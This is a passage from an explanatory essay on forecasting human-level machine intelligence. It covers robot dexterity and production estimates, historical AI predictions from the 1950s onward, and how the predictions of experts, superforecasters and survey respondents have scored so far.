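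The early evidence against Brooks is mixed. Physical Intelligence's robot with the key suggests that robots can do more with vision alone than he allows, though it doesn't show that vision is enough for most manual work. CATL's humanoids challenge him more directly, because if the company's claims are accurate and the robots pay for themselves, his ten-year forecast has already failed. But these robots plug in the same connectors all day at a fixed station, which is still very far from human dexterity, so his forecast for 2036 could easily prove right.

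Brooks's second argument is about deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. By Brooks's count, technologies that reshaped the world economy took over 50 years of use at scale to do so.

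Such base rates depend heavily on the starting point. Self-driving cars took 39 years to reach their present scale after the 1987 talk, but only 14 after Brooks rode in one on a public highway in 2012. If the laundry robots of 2026 are at the 1987 stage, wide use would come in the 2060s, but if they are at the 2012 stage, it could come around 2040. Slow deployment also doesn't affect when HLMI becomes feasible, so only the argument about dexterity is a reason to put that date later.

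Brooks has a commercial interest in the question too. His company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes for funding with humanoid makers, which are attracting billions of dollars from investors, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports. But he has also spent decades building robots, including humanoids. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows unusually well how untidy conditions there are.

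### Forecasts for particular tasks

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that machines could fold laundry by 2033. In the chart Grace and colleagues published, assembling LEGO from instructions also falls no later than about 2035, while wiring a house and doing a surgeon's job come later.

In 2023 the researchers expected some mental work, as well as manual work, to take a long time. The other tasks on the later part of the chart are writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The other individual occupation there is AI researcher. Between 2016 and 2023, however, they moved the date for AI researchers earlier and the dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later.

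Metaculus users forecast more specific milestones. The dates below are from October 2025.

| Milestone | 50% date | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergarten child | March 2027 | April 2025 – January 2030 | 219 |
| Tesla's robots are available to American consumers | May 2029 | July 2027 – June 2033 | 161 |
| A reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | April 2029 – June 2038 | 53 |

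Metaculus (2024) gave July 2041 for a robot that can change a nappy, nine years after its date for a general household robot. The gap suggests that forecasters don't expect a "general" robot to do everything a person does at home. On another page, Metaculus users gave an 18% chance that Tesla could mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, so they were much more doubtful than Musk.

Forecasters have since become more confident that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. They put the probability between 42% and 45% in October 2025. By July 2026 it was 74%, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, which had 112 forecasters. Part of the rise may have more to do with price than skill. Unitree already sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, and 1X's Neo costs exactly $20,000. A cheap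 robot that learned to water plants but spilled half the water might be enough for the question to resolve as yes, and the forecasters list uncertainty about the criteria as a reason for a higher estimate.

Brooks (2026) gives earliest dates instead of medians. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he keeps to his forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He doesn't expect an affordable robot that can navigate almost any American home before 2035, and he now thinks even that date may be too early. His dates for these products overlap with the Metaculus ranges, so he disagrees with its forecasters less than his language suggests.

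Forecasts about jobs must also account for adoption. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* covers how American employment in those occupations will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035, and its professional forecasters disagree. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoid robots experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have immature perception and dexterity. Yann Rivière, who also co-wrote the Epoch AI assessment, points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots.

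### Building enough robots

Rivière's point about numbers can be worked out. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If annual output starts at $P_0$ and doubles every $d$ years, the time needed to build $N$ robots is

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{N \ln 2}{P_0\, d}\right)$$

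If two billion people worldwide do manual work and one robot can do one person's job, automating a tenth of those jobs would take 200 million robots. Automating a tenth of the seven million American labouring and moving jobs would take 700,000. The table starts from the middle of 2025 and does not account for robots wearing out.

| Output doubles every | 700,000 robots | 200 million robots |
|---|---|---|
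| 6 months | mid-2028 | mid-2032 |
| 9 months | mid-2029 | 2035 |
| 12 months | mid-2030 | 2038 |
| 26 months | late 2033 | 2051 |

The number of jobs affects the dates in the last column less than the growth rate does. If there were four billion manual workers instead of two billion, each date would be only one doubling time later.

Denain and Rivière doubt that the six-month doubling time will last, because growth started from very low numbers and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. In one of their scenarios, the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027. The 26-month doubling time comes from Brooks, who describes the 38% annual growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as very high for a complex technology. At that rate, there would not be enough robots to do a tenth of the world's manual jobs until the middle of the century, even if they could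 do the work today.

A shortage of parts could also slow production. A humanoid needs reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière count six of one type, planetary reducers, in a typical humanoid. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if they were used for nothing else. With humanoid output doubling every six months, manufacturers would reach that limit around the start of 2028. Building two hundred million humanoids would take 400 years of planetary reducer production at the present rate. Suppliers can expand, and reducers are far easier to make than computer chips. But dexterous hands need many more moving parts, and if the industry adopts hands as complex as those of Optimus, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. The robots best suited to an electrician's job would therefore probably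 be among the slowest to build in large numbers.

The table also assumes that growth continues whether or not the robots are useful. A more realistic calculation starts when robots can do most manual tasks and demand jumps, which Denain and Rivière suppose happens at the end of 2027. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If output then doubled every year, the total would reach 200 million in late 2034 starting from 10 million a year, or in early 2037 starting from 2 million. On these assumptions, replacing a tenth of manual labour would take seven to nine years from when robots could do most manual tasks.

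Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic. He thinks manufacturers could be making a billion robots a year within about five years, largely by converting car factories. To reach that rate from Denain and Rivière's 10 million in the third year, output would have to double every three and a half months for two years. Neither estimate includes much of an effect from robots building robots, which could speed up production after the first few million.

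HLMI depends on the cost of robots, which will probably stay high until factories make them in large numbers, even though HLMI itself doesn't require anyone to build millions of them.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful figure would be the success rate in homes and workplaces that are new to the robot, as in Sunday Robotics' test. Small differences in this rate matter a lot for long jobs. A robot that gets 99.1% of steps right would complete a 200-step rewiring without a mistake only about 16% of the time, compared with 82% for one that gets 99.9% right. A robot that detects and corrects its own errors could manage with a lower rate. Ideally, an independent tester would choose the buildings, since a company may pick tidy ones.

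Success rates don't measure how often a person has to step in. A DYNA Robotics system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. It failed on about five napkins, or one every five hours, but nobody had to intervene. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, but says people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. If companies published the average number of working hours between interventions, buyers and forecasters could compare such robots directly.

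Interventions also have a large effect on cost. Suppose that a robot costs $K$ and lasts for $H$ working hours, that it takes $s$ times as long as a person, and that one supervisor on an hourly wage of $w$ looks after $n$ robots. The cost of getting through an hour's worth of human work is then roughly

$$C = s\left(\frac{K}{H} + \frac{w}{n}\right)$$

before electricity and repairs. The table assumes a robot that lasts 18,000 hours and is four times slower than a person, with a supervisor who earns $30 an hour. The prices are those of Neo and of Figure's humanoid.

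| Price of the robot | One supervisor for 2 robots | One supervisor for 10 robots |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $64 | $16 |
| $130,000 | $89 | $41 |

Only the cheap robot with little supervision costs less than a worker who earns $30 an hour. Todd expects that robots will eventually cost under $10,000 each and less than $1 an hour to run. Even then, an hour's worth of human work would cost about $62 if there were one supervisor for every two robots.

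## How dated predictions since the 1950s turned out

Most forecasts of when machines will be able to do human work are for dates that have not yet arrived. An exception is the prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, while Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline passed in 1980 or 1985, and machines still cannot do all that work.

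In the same passage, Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would automate. He expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and some manual work in rough surroundings, so an electrician would probably have kept working. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was describing anything like HLMI. Simon's machines might not have been cheap enough to count as HLMI, but he wrongly claimed that they would be able to do every kind of work. He was more accurate about employment. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he maintained that automation had not, on balance, pushed workers out of the labour market.

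### Other forecasts by the field's founders

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) calls the two men "extremely well-informed", so ignorance of the field doesn't explain the error. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal how intelligence works in general, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

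The mathematician I. J. Good published several dates for a machine that would match or surpass human intellect.

| Forecast made | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 1959 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | 1984 to 2004 |

Good was right to give ranges, but they were all too narrow. His 1965 forecast looks best because he said only that it was more likely than not to come true.

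The most notorious early forecast may be a fabrication. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with average human intelligence, able to "grease a car" and "play office politics". Minsky denied having said this, and a colleague complained that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation", so he was too optimistic even without the *Life* quotation.

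### What computer scientists thought in 1972

Many of their colleagues expected a much longer wait. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results, which total 101% because of rounding.

| Years until human-level computers | Share of respondents | Latest date | Result so far |
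|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | 1992 | Too early |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 | 42% | None | Open |

The respondents apparently had only five options, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have had to choose 50. The median answer was therefore 2022 at the latest. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* uses the poll to argue, correctly, that early researchers were not all embarrassingly optimistic. Still, 59% of respondents gave dates that have passed without such a machine. The pollsters didn't ask how confident anyone was, so some of these respondents may have thought their date only slightly more likely than not.

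The poll also took place seven to twelve years after Simon's forecast, and by then researchers had discovered how hard the problem was. The same people might have given earlier dates in 1962.

They may also have had reasons to make the machine sound distant. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the period, describes a June 1972 meeting where ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, discussed the dangers of machine intelligence and said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. The history calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. Worries about funding can encourage researchers to avoid bold claims, whereas people today suspect founders of naming early dates to raise money.

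### Which predictions survive

People remember Simon's prediction far better than the 1972 poll, even though the poll collected 63 answers by AI Impacts' count. A widely used collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven predictions from before 1980 besides those in the poll.

Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers contain no estimate of when human-level machines would arrive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", but he gave no year, so his prediction can't be counted as a successful dated forecast.

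Some outsiders were also more realistic than the leading insiders. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, admitted in a 1961 lecture that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube also dismissed AI in 1961, but largely because of a mathematical theorem that doesn't rule it out. Sceptics could be right about the 1970s just by predicting that AI wouldn't arrive by then, so their success is weak evidence that they understood the subject.

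For *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, Katja Grace compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. The dates predicted in the surveys were 0 to 23 years later than those in the statements. She calls her check "very cursory", and since the range starts at zero, the difference may sometimes be negligible.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) distinguishes two possible reasons why predictions are too early. People are more likely to volunteer a prediction when the date is exciting, which probably makes public statements less than a decade too early. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join the field, which may move a group's median about two decades earlier. Both figures are guesses from a time when typical forecasts lay decades ahead. Adding twenty years to a founder's forecast of 2028 would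 therefore be a crude correction, but treating that forecast as if it were drawn at random from informed opinion would be equally crude.

### The study of 95 predictions

The best-known attempt to measure the reliability of AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range, or the year to which the forecaster had given a 50% chance.

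The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many were about twenty years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions expert and 33 non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from the failed predictions of the past.

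Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

The twenty-year cluster looks suspicious because a forecaster can always promise the machine within a career but too late for an early embarrassment. It could also arise from honest reasoning. Suppose that someone thinks the necessary discovery is equally likely in any year, with a chance of

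$$p = 1 - 2^{-1/20} \approx 3.4\%$$

Someone who thinks the discovery has a 3.4% chance of happening each year will put the 50% date twenty years away, every year until it happens. If they are right about the yearly chance, the probability of sixty years passing without the discovery is $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight. The wait since the early 1960s is therefore evidence against their estimate, but far from a refutation.

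The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser sorted a cleaned version with 65 predictions and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series by one interviewer from 2011 and 2012. The collection has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. Because so few people in it named a date in those two decades, the old joke that AI is always twenty years away is wrong for at least that period.

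### The misread column

The claim about experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace, who had used the data for other work, noticed that the published file had no column showing who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) explains the mistake, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

They had apparently used the column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. The possible entries included "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The last seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that someone else had relied on experts. 62 predictions had this label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala also thought this was how the mistake had happened.

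An expert who gave an argument for a date could therefore end up among the non-experts. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, because the collection included several predictions by each. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the expert group. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, apart from other problems with about 30 entries. The groups were related to expertise, but too loosely to show whether it made a difference.

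Armstrong then compared four groups that Grace's team had formed from an edited version of the data. Here, "AGI researchers" are people who were trying to build human-level AI rather than systems for particular tasks.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

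Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions. If the groups were that small, the 13% in the last row would be a single prediction, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers about one time in nine.

The table suggests that people outside the field gave later dates than people trying to build human-level AI. That undermines the claim that the groups were indistinguishable, but it doesn't show which group was right. AGI researchers might have understood the problem better, or they might have chosen their work because they were optimists.

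Much of the original paper still holds after the correction. If experts' dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be far from the truth, whether or not outsiders do any better. Before Grace published the correction, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and again judged experts' AI dates to be unreliable.

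### When experts forecast well

Armstrong and Sotala summarise psychological research which found that experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly, quickly learn whether they were right, and can divide the problem into parts. An electrician's estimate for rewiring a house meets these conditions much better than a researcher's prediction of when HLMI will arrive.

| Condition | Estimating a rewiring job | Dating HLMI |
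|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Within days or weeks | None so far |
| Repeated cases | Hundreds of houses | One event |
| Separable parts | Rooms and circuits | Partly: computing power, software, robots |
| Experts agree | Usually | They differ by decades |
| Some error is acceptable | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought only the last condition clearly favoured AI forecasts. Conditions have improved somewhat since 2012, because trend models divide the problem into parts and forecasters have received feedback on many short-range questions since 2022. But predicting next year's software scores gives forecasters no practice at judging whether high scores will lead to a robot that can wire a house.

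Superforecasters get no more feedback on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than anyone else. Simple formulas often beat experts, but usually when analysts can test the formula on many past cases.

Project managers can often estimate reasonably well how long steady work will take. Events that depend mainly on a new idea are harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they can't tell how far away the missing idea is. Forecasts based on computing power assume that no such idea is missing. Half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so by their own account they were predicting the harder kind of event.

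These conditions are not enough to estimate how large the errors should be. AI Impacts points out that experts can predict some things very well, such as the existence of the Higgs boson. It considers AI forecasts less reliable than many others, but possibly still informative.

### The records of Kurzweil, Musk and Brooks

Nobody has built HLMI yet, so every forecast of it whose date has passed was too early. Forecasts that are too late can't be identified until HLMI exists. Counting both kinds of error therefore requires narrower predictions, some of which have come true.

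| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches his estimate of the brain's speed by about 2020 | Too early |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with free choice of destination in a major US city before 2032 | Apparently too late by at least seven years |
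| Brooks, 2018 | Suborbital tourist flights more often than weekly by 2026 | Too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | Right so far |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast missed by a factor of about 200, judging by the graphics cards in today's best home computers. His Turing test forecast could still come true, but that depends heavily on how long the conversation lasts and how hard the judges try. Two forecasts are too few to judge his overall record.

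Musk made his robotaxi prediction at a Tesla investor event in April 2019. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis all still had a human driver on board or in a car close behind. Musk has also pushed back his dates for humanoid robots. In July 2024 he posted that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, would be making large numbers for other companies in 2026. His date for supplying other companies is now the end of 2027.

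These misses are a good reason to discount Musk's deadlines, which are usually too early, but not everything his companies attempt. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew 46 times in the eight years before 2018, and by the start of 2026 it had flown 582 times. Brooks says he did not foresee growth on that scale.

Brooks is unusual in reviewing his predictions every year, and he plans to continue until 2050. He made them on 1 January 2018, when many readers thought him very pessimistic. After eight years, he judges that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

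Brooks's scoring method favours caution, however. Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if it happens sooner. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a perfect record until one of them arrived. Brooks also made a few predictions that something would happen by a given year, which are a harder test. He expected suborbital tourist flights more often than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies offering them paused its flights in 2024 and the other in January 2026. He also expected a major city to ban human-driven cars from a substantial area by 2031, which he now doubts.

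Brooks also judges his own predictions. In 2018 he forecast that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this forecast, though he admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the invention would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge might not count the forecast as correct.

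The driverless taxi prediction matters most, because a careful sceptic may have been too pessimistic about machines in the physical world. Waymo was carrying passengers in five major American cities in 2025. Brooks doesn't think this refutes him, because remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. That is a fair objection to the word "driverless". But he decided to count Waymo's cars, despite the remote staff, when judging another of his predictions, that such services would not reach 50 cities before 2028. The same standard should apply here, which makes his date of 2032 at least seven years too late.

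### What experts told Pew in 2014

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked technology experts how AI and robotics would affect jobs by 2025. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* reports that almost all of them expected huge technical advances, but they split evenly on what these would do to employment. Many of those who expected no net loss of jobs noted that machines had been replacing particular kinds of work for 200 years without causing lasting mass unemployment, and they saw no reason for the next decade to be different.

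They appear to have been right about that decade. Labour force participation in the United States was about the same in 2025 as in 2014. This rules out the collapse that some people feared, but it can't show whether AI and robots destroyed more jobs than they created. It is also little evidence about a machine that could do most jobs, because none existed by 2025.

Some respondents made more specific claims for 2025.

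| Respondent | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Hapgood, science writer | People will still wait on tables in medium-quality restaurants | Right |
| William Schrader, internet entrepreneur | Society will not allow self-driving vehicles to roam freely | Wrong in several American cities |
| Liam Pomfret, doctoral student | AI is unlikely to penetrate markets much | Wrong |

Schrader and Pomfret both expected society or regulators to hold the technology back, and both were too pessimistic. Schrader thought fear of job losses would be a major reason for slow adoption. Pomfret expected regulation of self-driving cars to lag, as it had with the internet, but chatbots, which don't depend on driving regulations, had hundreds of millions of users by 2025. An unnamed technology policy expert did better by treating invention and adoption separately. The expert expected self-driving cars within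 about five years but thought they would remain a niche product for more than 13. Waymo's fleet is still small even in San Francisco.

Other respondents named things they thought computers would never do. Celia Pearce, a professor of digital media, said computers would never fully achieve creativity, storytelling or communication. Language models now write stories and hold conversations, but her claim has no deadline and "fully" has no agreed test, so it can't be scored as right or wrong. Hapgood's claim about waiters is easy to score because he named a place, a year and something any customer could check.

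## Who was more accurate on AI forecasts that can now be scored

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions from 2022, though both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about when machines would fold laundry and probably much too pessimistic about when they would master difficult mathematics.

### The 2022 tournament

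By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the superforecasters' accuracy with the experts'. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

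| Probability given to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

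The experts' advantage on AI disappeared partly because the other questions covered very different subjects, including climate technology. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would make them more accurate than outsiders only when it does.

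Many of the remaining questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Two simple formulas do well on such questions. One assumes that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Individual forecasters didn't beat either formula. The trend formula still might not have predicted the Olympiad result, since a formula can miss a few surprises and do well over the whole set.

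The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Participants with expertise and those with a forecasting record differed little in accuracy, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile.

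Both groups also underestimated AI progress in an earlier exercise. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with results from 2021 to 2023. The actual scores were at the extreme upper end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Both exercises included the MATH test, so their results are not fully independent.

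### What one surprise is worth

The Olympiad question can be scored as a yes-or-no event. Because an AI did reach gold standard, the Brier scores are

$$(1-0.086)^2 \approx 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95$$

for the experts and the superforecasters. Both are terrible, since answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and they look fairly similar. The logarithmic score separates them more. It is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened, and lower is again better. The experts score 2.45 and the superforecasters 3.77. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between 9% and 2% once the event has happened, while the logarithmic score keeps rising as $p$ approaches zero.

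The experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability, which accounts for the difference of 1.32 between the logarithmic scores. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now be about 79% confident in the experts' forecast.

That is modest evidence. If no AI had won gold, the superforecasters would have had a slightly better Brier score, 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007. About 17 similar questions on which the event didn't happen would cancel the experts' whole lead from the Olympiad. A group that gives low probabilities will therefore score well on most questions and very badly on a few. A calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so a single surprise can't show that 2.3% was too low.

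The experts were ahead on all four AI tests, which is better evidence. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a combined factor of about 65. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so anyone who missed that would have missed all four. If they amount to one surprise, the factor is only between two and four. The experts probably understood AI progress better in 2022, but the evidence for this is little more than one correct judgement.

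### What researchers expected in 2016

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers by what dates HLMI and each of 32 specific tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked which tasks AI had mastered by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year, so he subtracted a year and scored the forecasts at five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had mastered ten tasks, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities.

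The researchers' Brier score was 0.21 in one edition of Levermore's analysis and 0.19 in another. To test whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, he multiplied or divided all their waiting times by 1.5. Either change worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29.

The researchers were better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than at predicting which ones. Someone who gave every task a 30% chance would have scored

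$$\frac{10}{32}(1-0.3)^2+\frac{22}{32}(0.3)^2 \approx 0.215$$

which is almost as good. This comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because the person who says 30% needs to know roughly how many tasks will succeed, and because Levermore usually rounded the researchers' probabilities down. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did contain some information about which tasks were easier.

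In most of their errors, the researchers overestimated AI's progress on video games or underestimated its progress on language and code. They had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being mastered by the scoring date, and AI had mastered four of them. The other four were three kinds of video-game challenge and folding laundry. Of the six tasks that AI mastered earlier than the researchers thought likely, five involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing good Python programs. The sixth was making a video from a photograph.

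In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could fold laundry as well as people within five and a half years, and a 90% chance within ten, or by about mid-2026. In February 2026 robots were still five to ten times slower than people, though some have since become very reliable at folding. If "as well as people" includes speed, even the 90% date was too early. Researchers surveyed in 2023 put the 50% date as late as 2033. Levermore also found no machine that could assemble any LEGO set or beat a human over five kilometres, but the 50% dates for those tasks were not until 2026.

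AI progressed in mathematics much faster than researchers expected. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 2051, and of proving theorems good enough for the top journals by 2066. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of the predictions, published on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. That summer AI agents also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and proof-checking software verified the results. Neither achievement is quite what the survey described, but both suggest that its dates were decades too late.

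According to Future Timeline (2017), a website that summarised the 2016 survey, the researchers also expected AI to outperform people at translating by 2024, writing school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and working in retail by 2031. The dates for translation and essays look about right or somewhat late. The other two forecasts cannot be scored yet, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates for both.

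### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people to forecast what would happen in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most had some experience of AI, but 80% of those had worked or studied in the field for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

| Measure | About the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
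|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
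| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts of test scores were good, except for Cybench, a hacking test on which some forecasters had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The forecast for SWE-bench was too high, but flaws in the test may partly explain this. In 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 SWE-bench problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that hadn't seen the answers would therefore have struggled to reach 88%.

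Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. By contrast, they expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

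The review also compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher test scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but chance could explain the difference. A year of results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's dates for HLMI.

### Reality against the *AI 2027* scenario

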